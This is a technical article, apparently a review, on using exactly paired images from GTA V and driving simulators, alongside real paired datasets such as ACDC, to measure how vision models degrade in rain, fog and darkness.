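The published test set covers just over 100 locations, or a little more than 900 images. If scenes are equally likely to have zero, one, two or three added objects, the average is 1.5, so 100 locations contain about 150 added cars, motorcycles and people. The set is large enough to compare how models handle roads and buildings under different lighting. Results for motorcycles or pedestrians depend on only a few dozen individuals, since the same ones appear in all nine conditions.

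Generating a scene with all nine images took 33.8 seconds on average on a computer with an RTX 2080, a gaming graphics card. Building the scene took 6.1 seconds, rendering the nine conditions took 23.7 seconds (about 2.6 per image), and connection and debugging functions took the remaining 4.0 seconds. At this rate, 10,000 scenes would take just under four days. A tester who needs only a sunny day and a sunny night could make a pair in about 15 seconds, if the other steps take the same time.

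### What the scripts cannot provide

Chianese and colleagues have no access to the game's source code or to what happens inside the functions they call. They can change only what the third-party tools allow. Exact distances and object sizes are only partly available, so they estimate some of them.

For the 2018 camera tool, Doan and colleagues made a rough estimate of the length of a game unit in metres. They made the main character walk, measured his stride at about 0.9 units, and assumed it was 0.762 metres, the average for an adult man. That makes one unit about 0.85 metres. If his stride is 10% longer than they assumed, every distance calculated this way is about 9% too short. Such an error would affect measurements such as how far away a model can still detect a pedestrian in fog, but not the pairing, because the program puts each object back at the same game coordinates.

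The framework also provides no ground truth for segmentation, so the team used pseudo-labels, taking a model's confident predictions on the sunny daytime image as the reference for the other eight. Labels can be obtained from GTA V, however. The wrapper method produced them for tens of thousands of frames, and a 2019 dataset called PreSIL includes both segmentation and depth maps from the game. A future version could combine a wrapper with the scripts. Even labelling by hand would be feasible, because all nine images of a scene can share one label map if they are exactly aligned. At the Cityscapes rate of 90 minutes per image, labelling 100 scenes would take 150 hours and cover 900 images.

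The scripts do not guarantee that a scene will render the same way every time. Objects occasionally appear in unexpected places, the game or the communication server can introduce random events, and the outside tools have bugs. Chianese and colleagues therefore recommend checking the images by hand and discarding any that are wrong. They give no failure rate, but each scene needs nine successful renders, so if 1% of renders failed independently, 8.6% of scenes would contain at least one bad image.

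A person can look through 900 images in an afternoon, but not the 90,000 that four days of rendering would produce. The team names automatic checking as future work. Rendering the sunny daytime image a second time would add only about 2.6 seconds per scene. This would catch scenes that vary from one rebuild to the next, but not an isolated failure in one of the other eight images.

The tools are also old. *DeepGTAV* requires version 1.0.1180.2 of the game or earlier, so anyone repeating the work with it needs an old copy of the game. Its instructions explain how to start the game without installing updates. VPilot's code last changed in September 2018, according to the repository listing in Ecosyste.ms' *VPilot*.

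### Coarse pairs for place recognition

Exact pairs are not the best choice for every task. In visual place recognition, a robot has to find earlier images of its current location, for example, by matching a night image to one taken by day. It will rarely return to exactly the same position, so the paired images should differ in viewpoint as well as lighting.

Scucchia, Ferrara and Maltoni (2025), in *From Gaming to Research*, made such a dataset with Script Hook V, DeepGTAV and the 2018 camera tool. They had the game drive a car along six routes in five conditions: sunny, overcast and rainy days, and clear and rainy nights. They recorded 111,850 colour images at ten frames per second, with a depth map and the camera's pose for each image. One route took about 135 seconds (1,349 frames) on the sunny day but about 99 seconds (985 frames) on the rainy night, so frames with the same number do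 not show the same spot.

The team matched the images by position instead. Their program starts a new place when, compared with each place already chosen, the camera is at least 100 metres away or its direction differs by at least 90 degrees. It then assigns an image to a place if the camera was within 10 metres and 20 degrees of the place's reference pose. This produced 20,919 images of 326 places. The tolerances are generous, since a parked car 30 metres ahead looks one and a half times as large when the camera is 10 metres closer. The pairs are deliberately coarse, and the team suggests adding small random changes to the route to vary the view further.

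To test the data, they trained a neural network to match day and night images of the same place. They trained one version on 125 places in GTA V and another on 125 places in Alderley, a dataset of real photographs. The two versions performed about equally well on photographs of 375 places in Tokyo, and a version trained on both datasets did better than either. The game images were therefore useful for training, but the experiment does not show how much of the remaining error comes from darkness and how much from the change in viewpoint.

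| Source of GTA V images | Same camera pose in each condition? | Same cars and people? | Labels or measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Playing for Data* | No | No | Class of each pixel |
| *Playing for Benchmarks* | No | No | Classes, individual objects, 3D boxes, optical flow |
| Doan and colleagues | Yes | Only if the street is empty | Camera pose |
| Scucchia and colleagues | Within 10 metres and 20 degrees of a reference | No | Depth, camera pose |
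| Chianese and colleagues | Yes | Yes, apart from occasional errors | None for segmentation |

### May researchers use the footage?

The publisher has allowed players to share footage under certain conditions since the game came out. Game Informer's *Rockstar Details Allowable Content And Uses Of Game Footage* (2013) reported the day before the release that players could not publish footage from before a game's release, reveal the plot, or post footage consisting only of the television programmes and other entertainment inside the game. The use also had to be non-commercial. Both the 2016 and 2017 papers cite this policy as allowing their work.

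The current version, which Rockstar Games last updated on January 10, 2025, keeps these conditions. It also prohibits videos that promote cheating in the online games, and it prohibits distributing or promoting unauthorized modifications that violate the company's rights. Script Hook V closes the game if the player enters the online mode, so the rule on online cheating should not affect these datasets. The rule on modifications is less clear because the policy does not specify which ones violate the company's rights.

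More importantly for researchers, a note at the end of the policy states that it covers occasional, non-commercial use by individual fans and does not apply to publication in books, magazines or digital publishing. The note does not mention research datasets, and a university that releases thousands of frames is not obviously an individual fan, even if it earns nothing from them. The company also reserves the right to have its material taken down at any time, and it considers licence requests case by case. A research group that wants to be sure its dataset will stay online would have to request a licence.

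*AI Generated Video Games Are Coming* (2023), a legal commentary, concludes that American courts could rule either way on a user who records gameplay that is then used to train an AI model. Take-Two, Rockstar's parent company, explicitly prohibits using content from another of its games, Homeworld 3, to develop or train generative AI. Those terms do not govern GTA V. Similar terms for GTA V would probably not affect testing a segmentation model, which creates no new content, but they could prohibit training an image generator to turn sunny streets into foggy ones.

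## What does exact pairing allow that photographs of the same place do not?

Pairing images in GTA V requires old software and manual checks, whereas anyone with a camera can photograph the same route twice. Several teams have taken such photographs, and the value of exact pairs depends on how closely those photographs match each other.

### How closely real photographs match

Sakaridis and colleagues paired the ACDC drives by GPS, using dynamic programming to match the bad-weather and clear-weather sequences as a whole while keeping the distances between matched positions small. Matching each bad-weather frame separately to the nearest clear-weather position can fail when a route has a loop, because the car passes some junctions twice and the nearest position may belong to the wrong pass. The camera recorded 30 frames a second, so at 50 km/h the frames are 46 cm apart. An ordinary GPS receiver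 can be wrong by several metres, so GPS limits the match more than the frame rate does.

*BTSeg* (2023), a training method that aligns the two images further before comparing them, leaves out the ACDC pairs unsuited to this step. *WeatherProof* (Gella, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) argues that the mismatches rule ACDC out for paired training. That may be true of methods that compare two images pixel by pixel, but rough pairs can still help. In tests by Sakaridis and colleagues, MGCDA, which needs only image-level matches, reached a mean IoU of 48.7% on ACDC, compared with 43.7% for the model it started from.

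Dark Zurich, an older night dataset, also has daytime counterparts for its images. It has 201 labelled night images, about a fifth as many as ACDC.

For *A Benchmark for Cross-Weather Traffic Scene Understanding*, Di, Zhang and colleagues recorded one route through Philadelphia six times: on a sunny day, a snowy day, two cloudy days, a dry night and a rainy night. They picked 226 locations and took one frame of each from every video. Annotators labelled all 1,356 images by hand and marked anything they couldn't identify as "undefined", a class that covers more of the night images than of the others. One of the two methods tested recognized 84.5% of pixels on the sunny day and 79.1% at night, averaged over 11 classes. Di and colleagues attribute the good night result to the undefined regions, which are left out of the score, so the method's mistakes there don't count.

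ACDC's annotators worked in two stages to avoid this problem. They first labelled only what they could identify with certainty in the bad-weather image, then used the clear partner and the surrounding video to fill in the rest. This took 3.3 hours per image on average. A dark patch of pavement usually has a label as a result, so a model's mistakes there lower its score. However, the 2021 release has human labels only for the bad-weather images, so *BTSeg* had to use the predictions of a model trained on Cityscapes for the clear partners.

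CADC+ (2025), a newer dataset from the University of Waterloo, pairs 74 snowy drives with clear drives on the same roads from the same period. Both have 3D box labels, although only every tenth frame of the clear training drives has them. A tester can use the dataset to measure how much worse a detector does in snow, but the cars on the road differ between the two drives in each pair.

Larsson, Stenborg and colleagues, in *A Cross-Season Correspondence Dataset for Robust Semantic Segmentation*, matched individual points instead of whole images. They used recordings of an 8.5 km route in Pittsburgh and a 10 km route in Oxford, each driven repeatedly over a year. They built a 3D model of each Pittsburgh drive from its photographs, but used laser scans for Oxford because the photographs were often blurred or overexposed. Two points from different drives match if each is the other's nearest neighbour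 and the gap between them is less than 1% of their distance from the camera. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a sideways gap of 1% spans 10 pixels in the image at any distance. The cameras also had to be within 50 cm of each other in Pittsburgh and within two metres in Oxford.

This produced tens of thousands of matched points for a typical pair of images. But during training, the team discarded every match that their model classified as a person, rider or vehicle in the reference image, because these had probably moved. The remaining matches allow close comparison of roads, walls and trees.

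WeatherProof has the most closely matched pairs of the real datasets discussed here. Gella and colleagues selected them from two earlier collections, GT-RAIN and WeatherStream. The scene differs so little between the two images in each pair that they share one label map. The label classes don't include cars or people.

### Splitting a change in score

Suppose a model scores 0.80 on a daytime photograph and 0.55 on its night partner. The two photographs differ in light, in contents (who and what is on the street) and in viewpoint. Let M(l, c, v) be the model's score, where each letter is 0 for the daytime version and 1 for the night version. Changing one thing at a time gives three separate effects:

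L = M(1,0,0) − M(0,0,0)
C = M(0,1,0) − M(0,0,0)
V = M(0,0,1) − M(0,0,0)

These usually don't add up to the whole change because one factor can make another worse. A distant pedestrian may be slightly harder to see than a near one by day and much harder at night. The interaction between light and contents is

LC = M(1,1,0) − M(1,0,0) − M(0,1,0) + M(0,0,0),

and LV and CV have the same form. A last term, LCV, covers whatever is left when all three change together. The full change is then

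M(1,1,1) − M(0,0,0) = L + C + V + LC + LV + CV + LCV.

In a hypothetical example, darkness alone lowers the score from 0.80 to 0.70, night traffic in daylight lowers it from 0.80 to 0.74, and both changes together lower it to 0.56. The effect of darkness (L) is then −0.10, the effect of traffic (C) is −0.06, and their interaction (LC) is 0.56 − 0.70 − 0.74 + 0.80 = −0.08. If the shifted camera lowers the score by another 0.01 without interacting with the other changes, the total change is −0.25. Comparing the photographs gives only this total, and darkness alone accounts for less than half of it.

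| Images | Are the contents the same? | Is the viewpoint the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes by day, BDD100K at night | No, and the place differs too | No |
| ACDC, the six Philadelphia drives, CADC+ | Buildings mostly, traffic no | Roughly |
| Larsson and colleagues | Yes for the matched points, which leave out traffic | Within 0.5 or 2 metres |
| SELMA | Buildings yes, traffic no | Yes |
| WeatherProof | Almost, but no cars or people among the classes | Almost |
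| Virtual KITTI's weather and light variations, PairedGTA | Yes, apart from rendering errors | Yes |

When both images have the same contents, C and every interaction that includes it disappear. The same applies to viewpoint, so an exact pair leaves only L.

A simulator can also isolate the effect of traffic. *Semantic Road Layout Understanding by Generative Adversarial Inpainting* (2018) used CARLA to make 11,913 aligned pairs with and without moving objects, keeping the weather fixed. The simulations fell out of alignment over time, often after the car stopped and restarted, so the team made many short runs of 1,000 frames. Pairs like these can provide a model's daytime scores with and without traffic. Rendering both versions again at night would provide the other two scores needed to measure how traffic and darkness interact.

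The measured value of L depends on which contents the experimenter holds fixed. In the example, darkness causes a drop of 0.10 with the daytime traffic but 0.74 − 0.56 = 0.18 with the night traffic. Both numbers are correct, but someone who wants to know how much darkness matters on real night streets should fill the simulated streets with the kind of traffic found there, and photographs are the better guide to that traffic.

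Differences in what the photographs contain can noticeably affect results. Sakaridis and colleagues trained a separate copy of the segmentation model DeepLabv3+ for each condition in ACDC and tested it on that condition. The rain model had a mean IoU of 73.5% and the night model 59.2%. The night model scored only slightly lower than the rain model on cars (85.0% against 90.4%), but much lower on trucks (8.3% against 67.7%). Darkness should affect cars and trucks in similar ways, so a likely explanation is that the night images contain few trucks to learn from or to be tested on. If the night model had matched the rain model on trucks, its mean over the 19 classes would have been 3.1 points higher, about a fifth of the gap between the two models.

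Sakaridis and colleagues also found that scores for people, riders and bicycles were lowest in fog. They think the cause is probably lost contrast combined with the low resolution of distant objects. This is plausible, but the people in the foggy images may also have been farther away. Rendering the same people at the same distances with and without fog would show how much simulated fog itself lowers the scores.

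### Better in bad weather, or better at everything?

Pairs can also show whether a training method makes a model more resistant to weather or just better in general. Gella and colleagues trained two large vision models, InternImage and ConvNeXt, in three ways: on bad-weather images only, on both images of each pair, and on both with additions meant to make the model ignore the weather. These include penalties for treating the two images of a pair differently and a component that estimates the mix of rain, fog and snow. The table shows the mean IoU of each version on clear and bad-weather images.

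| Model and training | Clear | Bad weather | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternImage, bad weather only | 53.0 | 43.3 | 9.6 |
| InternImage, pairs | 53.2 | 45.2 | 8.0 |
| InternImage, pairs and additions | 55.0 | 51.3 | 3.7 |
| ConvNeXt, bad weather only | 48.0 | 40.1 | 8.0 |
| ConvNeXt, pairs | 49.9 | 40.9 | 9.0 |
| ConvNeXt, pairs and additions | 54.3 | 43.9 | 10.4 |

InternImage and ConvNeXt both improved in bad weather. For InternImage, the gap between clear-weather and bad-weather results shrank by more than half, as intended. For ConvNeXt, the gap grew because the model improved more on clear images than on degraded ones. A reader who saw only the bad-weather results would conclude that the method made both models more robust.

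### Comparing outputs without labels

Pixel-aligned images share one label map, so if a model labels the same pixel differently by day and at night, at least one of its predictions is wrong. An evaluator can detect this error without the ground truth.

This puts limits on the error at night. Let e₀ be the share of pixels the model gets wrong by day, e₁ the share it gets wrong at night, and D the share where its two outputs differ. A pixel can be wrong at night in two ways. Either it was also wrong by day, which applies to at most e₀ of the pixels, or it was right by day, in which case the two outputs differ. So e₁ can be at most e₀ + D. And since every disagreement involves at least one error, D can be at most e₀ + e₁. Together,

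D − e₀ ≤ e₁ ≤ D + e₀.

If a model is wrong on 5% of pixels by day and gives a different answer on 20% of pixels at night, its night error is between 15% and 25%. Measuring the daytime error still requires labels, but clear images are much easier to label than dark ones.

These limits do not hold for coarsely paired photographs. If the true class differs at 12% of pixel positions because the traffic and camera have moved, a perfect model's predictions would also differ at those positions, and a tester without labels would mistake this for poor performance in the dark.

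Training methods can work around the mismatch. For example, *Image-to-Image Translation for Autonomous Driving from Coarsely-Aligned Image Pairs* (2022) uses photographs from a 15 km route driven repeatedly in different weather to train a model that turns night or snowy images into sunny ones. Its training objective masks foreground objects and tolerates small misalignments. This is reasonable for training, but in a test, masking the foreground would remove many of the objects the tester most wants to know about.

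A model can give the same output for both images in an exact pair and still be wrong. For example, a model that labels every pixel "road" gives identical outputs by day and at night. Larsson and colleagues faced this problem in training. They rewarded their network for giving matched points the same label, which it could have done by predicting one class everywhere in the Pittsburgh and Oxford images. To prevent this, they added 66 roughly labelled images from Pittsburgh and 40 from Oxford. A tester can guard against the problem by first checking the model's accuracy on clear images.

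### Needing fewer scenes

Some streets are harder for a vision model than others in any conditions. A model may score 0.50 by day and 0.46 at night at a crowded junction, but 0.90 and 0.88 on an empty motorway. These differences between streets add noise to the comparison when the day and night images come from different places, but most of that noise cancels when they come from the same scenes.

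Let A be a scene's score by day and B its score at night, with means μ_A and μ_B and standard deviations σ_A and σ_B. The variance of the difference is the average of its squared deviation from the mean:

Exact pairing can give a more precise estimate of how a change in conditions affects a vision model. Let A and B be the model's scores on two images of the same simulated scene, one in clear weather and one in fog, with means μ_A and μ_B across scenes. The variance of the difference is Var(A − B) = E[(A − μ_A)²] + E[(B − μ_B)²] − 2E[(A − μ_A)(B − μ_B)]. The last expectation is the covariance, which is positive when scenes that are harder in clear weather also tend to be harder in fog. A larger covariance reduces the variance of the difference if the other two terms stay the same. Photographs of the same place taken at different times may also differ in traffic, pedestrians and camera position,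 which can weaken this correlation and make the effect of fog harder to isolate.

The first two terms are σ_A² and σ_B². The average in the last term is the covariance, which equals ρσ_Aσ_B, where ρ is the correlation between the day and night scores. Therefore

Var(A − B) = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B.

A model tested on 100 scenes might have scores with a standard deviation of 0.15 in each condition and an average drop of 0.03 at night. If the day and night images are unrelated, the correlation ρ between their scores is 0, so the difference has a variance of 0.0225 + 0.0225 = 0.045 and a standard deviation of 0.212. Dividing by √100 gives a standard error of 0.0212, so the drop is 1.4 standard errors and could easily be chance. If the images are paired and ρ is 0.9, the variance is 0.045 − 0.0405 = 0.0045 and the standard error is 0.0067, so the same drop is 4.5 standard errors.

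| Correlation between day and night scores | Standard error | Drop of 0.03 in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0212 | 1.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.0177 | 1.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.0134 | 2.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.0067 | 4.5 |

To reach 4.5 standard errors without pairing, the tester would need 1,000 images in each condition instead of 100.

The correlation of 0.9 is an assumption, and a tester should calculate the real value from the scores. It will be lower if darkness affects some scenes much more than others, for example because only some streets have lamps. Scores from coarse pairs are also somewhat correlated, since a complicated junction tends to be hard on every drive, so coarse pairs share part of this advantage. But adding more coarse pairs can't remove a systematic difference in what the images contain, such as emptier pavements at night.

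The formula works for scores that a tester can calculate for each scene. IoU is usually calculated from pixel counts added up over the whole dataset, so the tester can estimate its standard error by resampling instead. The tester draws 100 scenes at random with replacement, keeping the day and night images of each scene together, and recalculates the difference in IoU. After a few thousand repeats, the standard deviation of these differences estimates the standard error.

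### Many scenes, one city

The standard error above assumes that the scenes are independent, but scenes from one virtual city are not, because the game reuses the same car models, building textures and pedestrians. If a model confuses one kind of shop front with a bus when it gets dark, the mistake will appear in every street that has that shop front. Rendering nine versions of each scene doesn't add independent scenes either, so 900 images of 100 locations still count as only 100 scenes.

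Suppose the 100 scenes come from 20 neighbourhoods with five scenes each, and the drops within a neighbourhood have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of the average drop is then 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3 = 2.2 times as large as it would be if the scenes were independent. The 100 scenes give about as much precision as 45 independent ones, and the average drop is 3.0 standard errors instead of 4.5.

A tester can estimate this correlation from the data, but one city can't show how much cities differ from each other. If the average drop varies between cities with a standard deviation of 0.02, the standard error of the result as an estimate for cities in general is √(0.02² + 0.0067²) = 0.021. The drop of 0.03 is then 1.4 standard errors from zero, the same as without pairing. More scenes from the same game would barely reduce the standard error, but adding a second and third virtual city would reduce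 it a lot.

Real datasets are similarly limited in the places or weather they cover. All of ACDC's recordings come from Switzerland, although images from the same recording are at least 20 seconds or 50 metres apart and no area appears in both the training and test sets. The Philadelphia set covers a single route. In the translation study, each kind of weather comes from one drive, so all 1,138 snowy test images show snow from the same day. A simulator that uses one fog setting for every scene has the same problem.

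### The game images against ACDC

Chianese and colleagues tried to show the value of exact pairs by running the same analysis on their game images and on ACDC. They compared clear days with clear nights for two classes, cars and people. For each image, they counted the pixels that a model assigned to the class with a confidence of at least 0.9. They took the 25 scenes with the highest counts by day and calculated the Spearman correlation between the day and night counts. This correlation depends only on how the scenes rank. It is 1 if they rank in the same order by day and by night, and near 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

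| Class and dataset | SegFormer-B5 | Mask2Former Swin-L |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, game images | 0.991 | 0.824 |
| People, ACDC | 0.300 | 0.259 |

The two correlations that Chianese and colleagues quote in their text, 0.991 for cars in the game and 0.300 for people in ACDC, differ in class as well as dataset. People are smaller than cars and harder to see in the dark, so their correlation would probably be lower even with perfect pairs. The text gives no numbers for comparisons within the same class, only descriptions. They describe people in the game as "less stable" than cars but still much more consistent than people in ACDC, and cars in ACDC as showing "reduced consistency". The game images are therefore more consistent within each class, but the difference between 0.991 and 0.300 overstates the effect of pairing by an unknown amount.

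With only 25 scenes, the values are also imprecise. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval around 0.300 runs from about −0.12 to 0.63.

The game scenes also differ from those in ACDC. A car 10 metres away covers about 16 times as many pixels as one 40 metres away, so if distances in the game scenes vary that much, the scenes will keep their order even after large losses at night. ACDC has 1,006 night images, and the 25 with the most people by day may have similar counts. If so, small changes would reorder them.

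A model can also have a high correlation while missing many of the car pixels. If it lost exactly half the car pixels in every night image, the order of the images would stay the same and the correlation would be 1. Mask2Former Swin-L had a correlation of 0.824 for cars but kept only 28.2% of the reference car pixels at night.

Choosing ACDC scenes by their daytime counts also biases the comparison. A street might have three people on average, both by day and at night, with the number varying from drive to drive. Many of the daytime images with the highest counts will show an unusually large crowd, perhaps eight people. The matching night images will have about three, so even a perfect model would appear to miss most of the people after dark. Exact pairs avoid this because the same eight people appear in both images.

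The low correlations are consistent with ACDC's pairs containing different people, but they don't show how much of the effect comes from that and how much from the models' poor performance in the dark. Two tests could separate these causes. The night images already have human labels, so annotators could mark the people in the 25 daytime photographs and compare the true pixel counts. If those counts also had a correlation of about 0.3, the mismatch alone would be enough to explain the result. Chianese and colleagues could also use the game to render the same 100 locations at night with new cars and people, then repeat the analysis. Because the renderer, streets and models would stay the same, any fall in the correlation would come from breaking the pairs.

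None of this affects ACDC's accuracy scores, which compare a model's output on a night image with the human labels for that same image. The clear partner is used only to help the annotators. According to Sakaridis and colleagues, HRNet, a model trained on Cityscapes, had a mean IoU of 20.6% on the night images, while RefineNet, another model with the same training, had 29.0%. Both models were tested on the same photographs, so neither had easier streets or traffic. For choosing between models for use at night, this comparison on real photographs is more useful than one on game images. But HRNet scores about 80% on Cityscapes, and ACDC can't show how much of the drop is due to darkness and how much to different streets, traffic and cameras.

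## What have paired tests shown about weather and light?

In 2016, Gaidon and colleagues made the first measurements with the traffic held fixed, running two car trackers on Virtual KITTI's five clear clones and all their variations. Both trackers linked boxes from the same car detector, which the team had trained on real KITTI photographs. DP-MCF searches for the best-scoring set of paths through all the boxes in a video, while MDP was trained on 12 real videos to match new boxes to existing tracks. The table gives each tracker's MOTA on the clones and the change under each condition, in percentage points.

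| Condition | DP-MCF | MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Clear clone | 82.2 | 86.0 |
| Overcast | −2.0 | −4.0 |
| Morning | −2.8 | −5.1 |
| Sunset | −6.8 | −6.3 |
| Rain | −7.8 | −12.0 |
| Fog | −45.2 | −57.4 |
| Camera turned 15° right | −2.9 | −5.9 |
| Camera turned 15° left | −8.1 | −4.5 |

Fog did far more damage than anything else, almost all of it through missed cars. DP-MCF's recall fell by 43.3 points in fog, while its precision rose by 1.1. Its correct boxes fitted the true boxes 4 points better than on the clear clones, and its identity switches fell from 21 to 4. Both scores probably improved because the tracker had lost the distant cars, which are the hardest to box and follow, and was being scored on the near ones.

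Fog also reversed the order of the two trackers. MDP led by 3.8 points in clear weather and trailed by 8.4 in fog. Gaidon and colleagues think MDP had adapted too closely to the sunny videos it was trained on. They write that its score fell more than DP-MCF's under all conditions, but their table shows two exceptions, sunset and the camera turned left.

Turning the camera 15 degrees to the left reduced DP-MCF's performance slightly more than heavy rain did. A similar mismatch in camera angle between two photographs could therefore be mistaken for an effect of rain. However, all these figures are averages over only five videos, and the effect of the camera angle nearly vanished when a later team repeated the test with a newer detector.

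### The same streets in a newer engine

In *Virtual KITTI 2*, Cabon, Murray and Humenberger (2020) re-rendered the five worlds in a later version of Unity. They kept the geometry and the cars' paths but replaced the materials, improved the lighting and added post-processing. They then ran DP-MCF, now with a Faster R-CNN detector, on both the old images (version 1.3.1) and the new ones.

| Condition | Old images | New images |
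|---|---|---|
| Clear clone | 90.1 | 91.2 |
| Overcast | −4.5 | −0.3 |
| Morning | −6.4 | −0.9 |
| Sunset | −7.5 | −2.5 |
| Rain | −29.8 | −16.5 |
| Fog | −72.8 | −79.6 |
| Camera turned 15° right | −1.3 | −1.1 |
| Camera turned 15° left | −0.5 | −1.1 |

Changes in light lower performance much less on the new images than on the old ones. Cabon and colleagues do not establish why, saying only that the two versions implement the conditions so differently that the results are hard to compare. The new sunset may be milder than the old one, or the detector, which was trained on photographs, may perform better when the light looks more like that in a photograph. The new images do seem closer to real ones in at least one respect, since a detector trained on them reached a MOTA of 71.5% on real videos, against 60.6% for one trained on the old images.

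The team also tuned the tracker's settings separately for each comparison, which is why the same real videos scored 90.1% in one and 91.5% in the other. That difference is small next to the changes for morning and overcast, so the rendering is probably most of the explanation.

Within one version of the dataset, a paired test can show that rain hurts a tracker more than sunset does. It can't show that rain in general lowers its score by 30 points, or by 17, because the size of the drop depends as much on the detector as on how the engine renders rain. On the original images in 2016, DP-MCF had a MOTA of 37.0% in fog. With the newer detector and version 1.3.1 of the images, it did better in clear weather but had a MOTA of only 17.3% in fog.

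The ranking of conditions also depends on the task. Cabon and colleagues tested GANet, a network that estimates depth from how far each point shifts between the left and right camera images. Its average error over the five scenes was 1.11 pixels on the clear clones, 1.12 under cloud, 1.16 at sunset, 1.18 in the morning, 1.42 in fog and 1.45 in rain. Rain was slightly worse than fog for this task, but much less harmful than fog for tracking cars.

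A second network, SfmLearner, estimates depth from a single camera. On one scene, its average error with the old images was 5.10 on the clear clone and 5.71 under cloud. With the new images, it was 6.95 on the clear clone and 4.92 under cloud. The new rendering made the clear image harder than the overcast one, although the clear image is usually assumed to be the easiest. A tester should check the clear score before treating every difference from it as a loss.

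### Reference consistency

Virtual KITTI has correct labels for every condition, but PairedGTA has only pseudo-labels, which SegFormer-B5, a large segmentation model, generated from the sunny daytime image. These cover only the pixels where SegFormer-B5's confidence is above 0.6. Chianese and colleagues measured how closely a tested model's output in bad conditions agrees with these pseudo-labels.

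Let Ω(k,c) be the set of pixels in scene k whose pseudo-label is class c, and let ŷ(k,i,u) be the class that the tested model gives pixel u under condition i. The reference consistency for class c is

ξ_c(i) = Σ_k #{u in Ω(k,c) : ŷ(k,i,u) = c} / Σ_k |Ω(k,c)|.

The numerator is the number of reference pixels of class c that the model still assigns to c, and the denominator is the total number of reference pixels of class c, both summed over all scenes.

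In the sunny version of a ten-pixel image, SegFormer-B5 might label five pixels as road, three as car and one as person, and have low confidence in the tenth, which is then excluded. In the night version, another model labels four of the road pixels as road and the fifth as car, two of the car pixels as car and the third as building, and the person pixel as road. Its consistency is 4/5 = 0.80 for road, 2/3 = 0.67 for car and 0 for person. The mean over the three classes is only 0.49, although the model matches SegFormer-B5's labels on six of the nine valid pixels, because the single person pixel has as much influence on the mean as the five road pixels together.

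The road pixel that the model mistook for a car lowers the score for road but does not change the score for car. IoU would count the error against both classes, and the IoU for car would be 2/(2 + 1 + 1) = 0.50. Reference consistency is a form of recall, so a model can raise its score for a class by predicting that class too often.

### Eight models in GTA V

Chianese and colleagues applied the measure to eight models trained on Cityscapes. The published scores cover three of the eight altered conditions: rain by day, a sunny sunset and a clear night. They do not include fog, which reduced performance the most in Virtual KITTI. Each score is a mean over 17 classes, in percent.

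| Model | Rain | Sunset | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer-B5 | 79.9 | 76.4 | 53.2 |
| Mask2Former Swin-L | 66.4 | 68.1 | 51.4 |
| SegFormer-B2 | 62.8 | 59.6 | 39.0 |
| Mask2Former Swin-S | 62.7 | 61.3 | 45.9 |
| SegFormer-B0 | 59.2 | 45.5 | 34.6 |
| DeepLabV3+ | 57.5 | 53.7 | 43.3 |
| PIDNet-M | 49.5 | 45.2 | 27.7 |
| DDRNet-23 | 37.1 | 29.8 | 17.7 |

Every model scored lowest at night. The two at the bottom, PIDNet-M and DDRNet-23, are small convolutional networks built for speed. The class scores of the two best models are less orderly than their means:

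| Class | SegFormer-B5: rain | Sunset | Night | Mask2Former Swin-L: rain | Sunset | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 97.0 | 97.5 | 95.7 | 96.8 | 98.0 | 96.6 |
| Building | 90.6 | 90.1 | 94.4 | 82.4 | 80.3 | 88.4 |
| Sky | 98.8 | 98.5 | 41.4 | 98.2 | 97.1 | 90.5 |
| Car | 91.9 | 97.8 | 84.7 | 85.6 | 93.9 | 28.2 |
| Person | 88.2 | 77.3 | 89.0 | 87.3 | 60.1 | 83.9 |
| Traffic light | 25.3 | 73.6 | 35.1 | 12.2 | 45.3 | 45.4 |
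| Traffic sign | 88.0 | 72.9 | 13.5 | 71.9 | 43.2 | 5.0 |
| Motorcycle | 89.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 88.5 | 0.0 | 99.2 |
| Bicycle | 96.0 | 78.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 68.3 | 0.0 |

Both models still label most large surfaces correctly, including more than 95% of the road in all three conditions. SegFormer-B5 mislabels the night sky, but this matters little for driving. At night, however, none of the eight models correctly labels more than 13.5% of traffic sign pixels.

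All eight models kept more of the people at night than at sunset, but fewer of the cars. The people and cars are the same in both images, so a change in traffic can't explain this. Perhaps street lamps and headlights make pedestrians stand out at night, while a low sun leaves them in shadow. Rendering the night scenes again with those lights off would test the first part of this explanation.

### A model scored against its own labels

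SegFormer-B5 ranks first in all three conditions, but the reference is its own output on the sunny image. Its score therefore starts at 100% and falls only when the condition changes its output. Any other model whose output on the sunny image differs from the reference starts lower. If a model matches 60% of the reference pixels in the sun and 50% at night, it is 50 points short of a perfect score at night, but only 10 of those points were lost to darkness. The other 40 come from differences already present in the sun.

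Chianese and colleagues acknowledge that the pseudo-labels may partly bias the result in favour of SegFormer-B5. They do not report how well the other seven models match the reference on the sunny image, which is needed to correct for this bias. Some mismatch on that image is almost certain. DDRNet-23 keeps 0.2% of terrain pixels in rain, 0.5% at sunset and 1.7% at night. Because these scores are close to zero in three such different conditions, its terrain labels probably never matched SegFormer-B5's, even on the sunny image.

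Rare classes are a separate problem. In rain, SegFormer-B5 keeps 96.0% of the bicycle pixels and the other seven models keep none. Four of those seven keep between 68% and 80% of the same pixels at sunset, so they can recognize whatever is there as a bicycle. All eight models score 0.0 on motorcycles at sunset and on riders at night.

Exact zeros across so many models suggest that these classes contain very few objects. The pixels labelled "bicycle" may also belong to motorcycles, since the team mentions motorcycles, but not bicycles, among the objects it adds. If most models switch from one name to the other as the light changes, the scores for both classes will jump between 0 and nearly 100 even though the models' perception has barely worsened. Alternatively, the motorcycle may not have appeared in the right place at sunset, a kind of error the team warns about. Checking the images would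 show which explanation is right.

These classes strongly affect the means. Bicycles alone account for 5.6 of the 13.5 points by which SegFormer-B5 leads Mask2Former Swin-L in rain. The next table leaves out riders, motorcycles and bicycles and averages the remaining 14 classes.

| Model | Rain: 17 classes | 14 classes | Sunset: 17 classes | 14 classes | Night: 17 classes | 14 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
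| SegFormer-B5 | 79.9 | 77.7 | 76.4 | 80.4 | 53.2 | 64.6 |
| Mask2Former Swin-L | 66.4 | 69.0 | 68.1 | 71.0 | 51.4 | 55.3 |
| DDRNet-23 | 37.1 | 35.9 | 29.8 | 31.4 | 17.7 | 21.5 |

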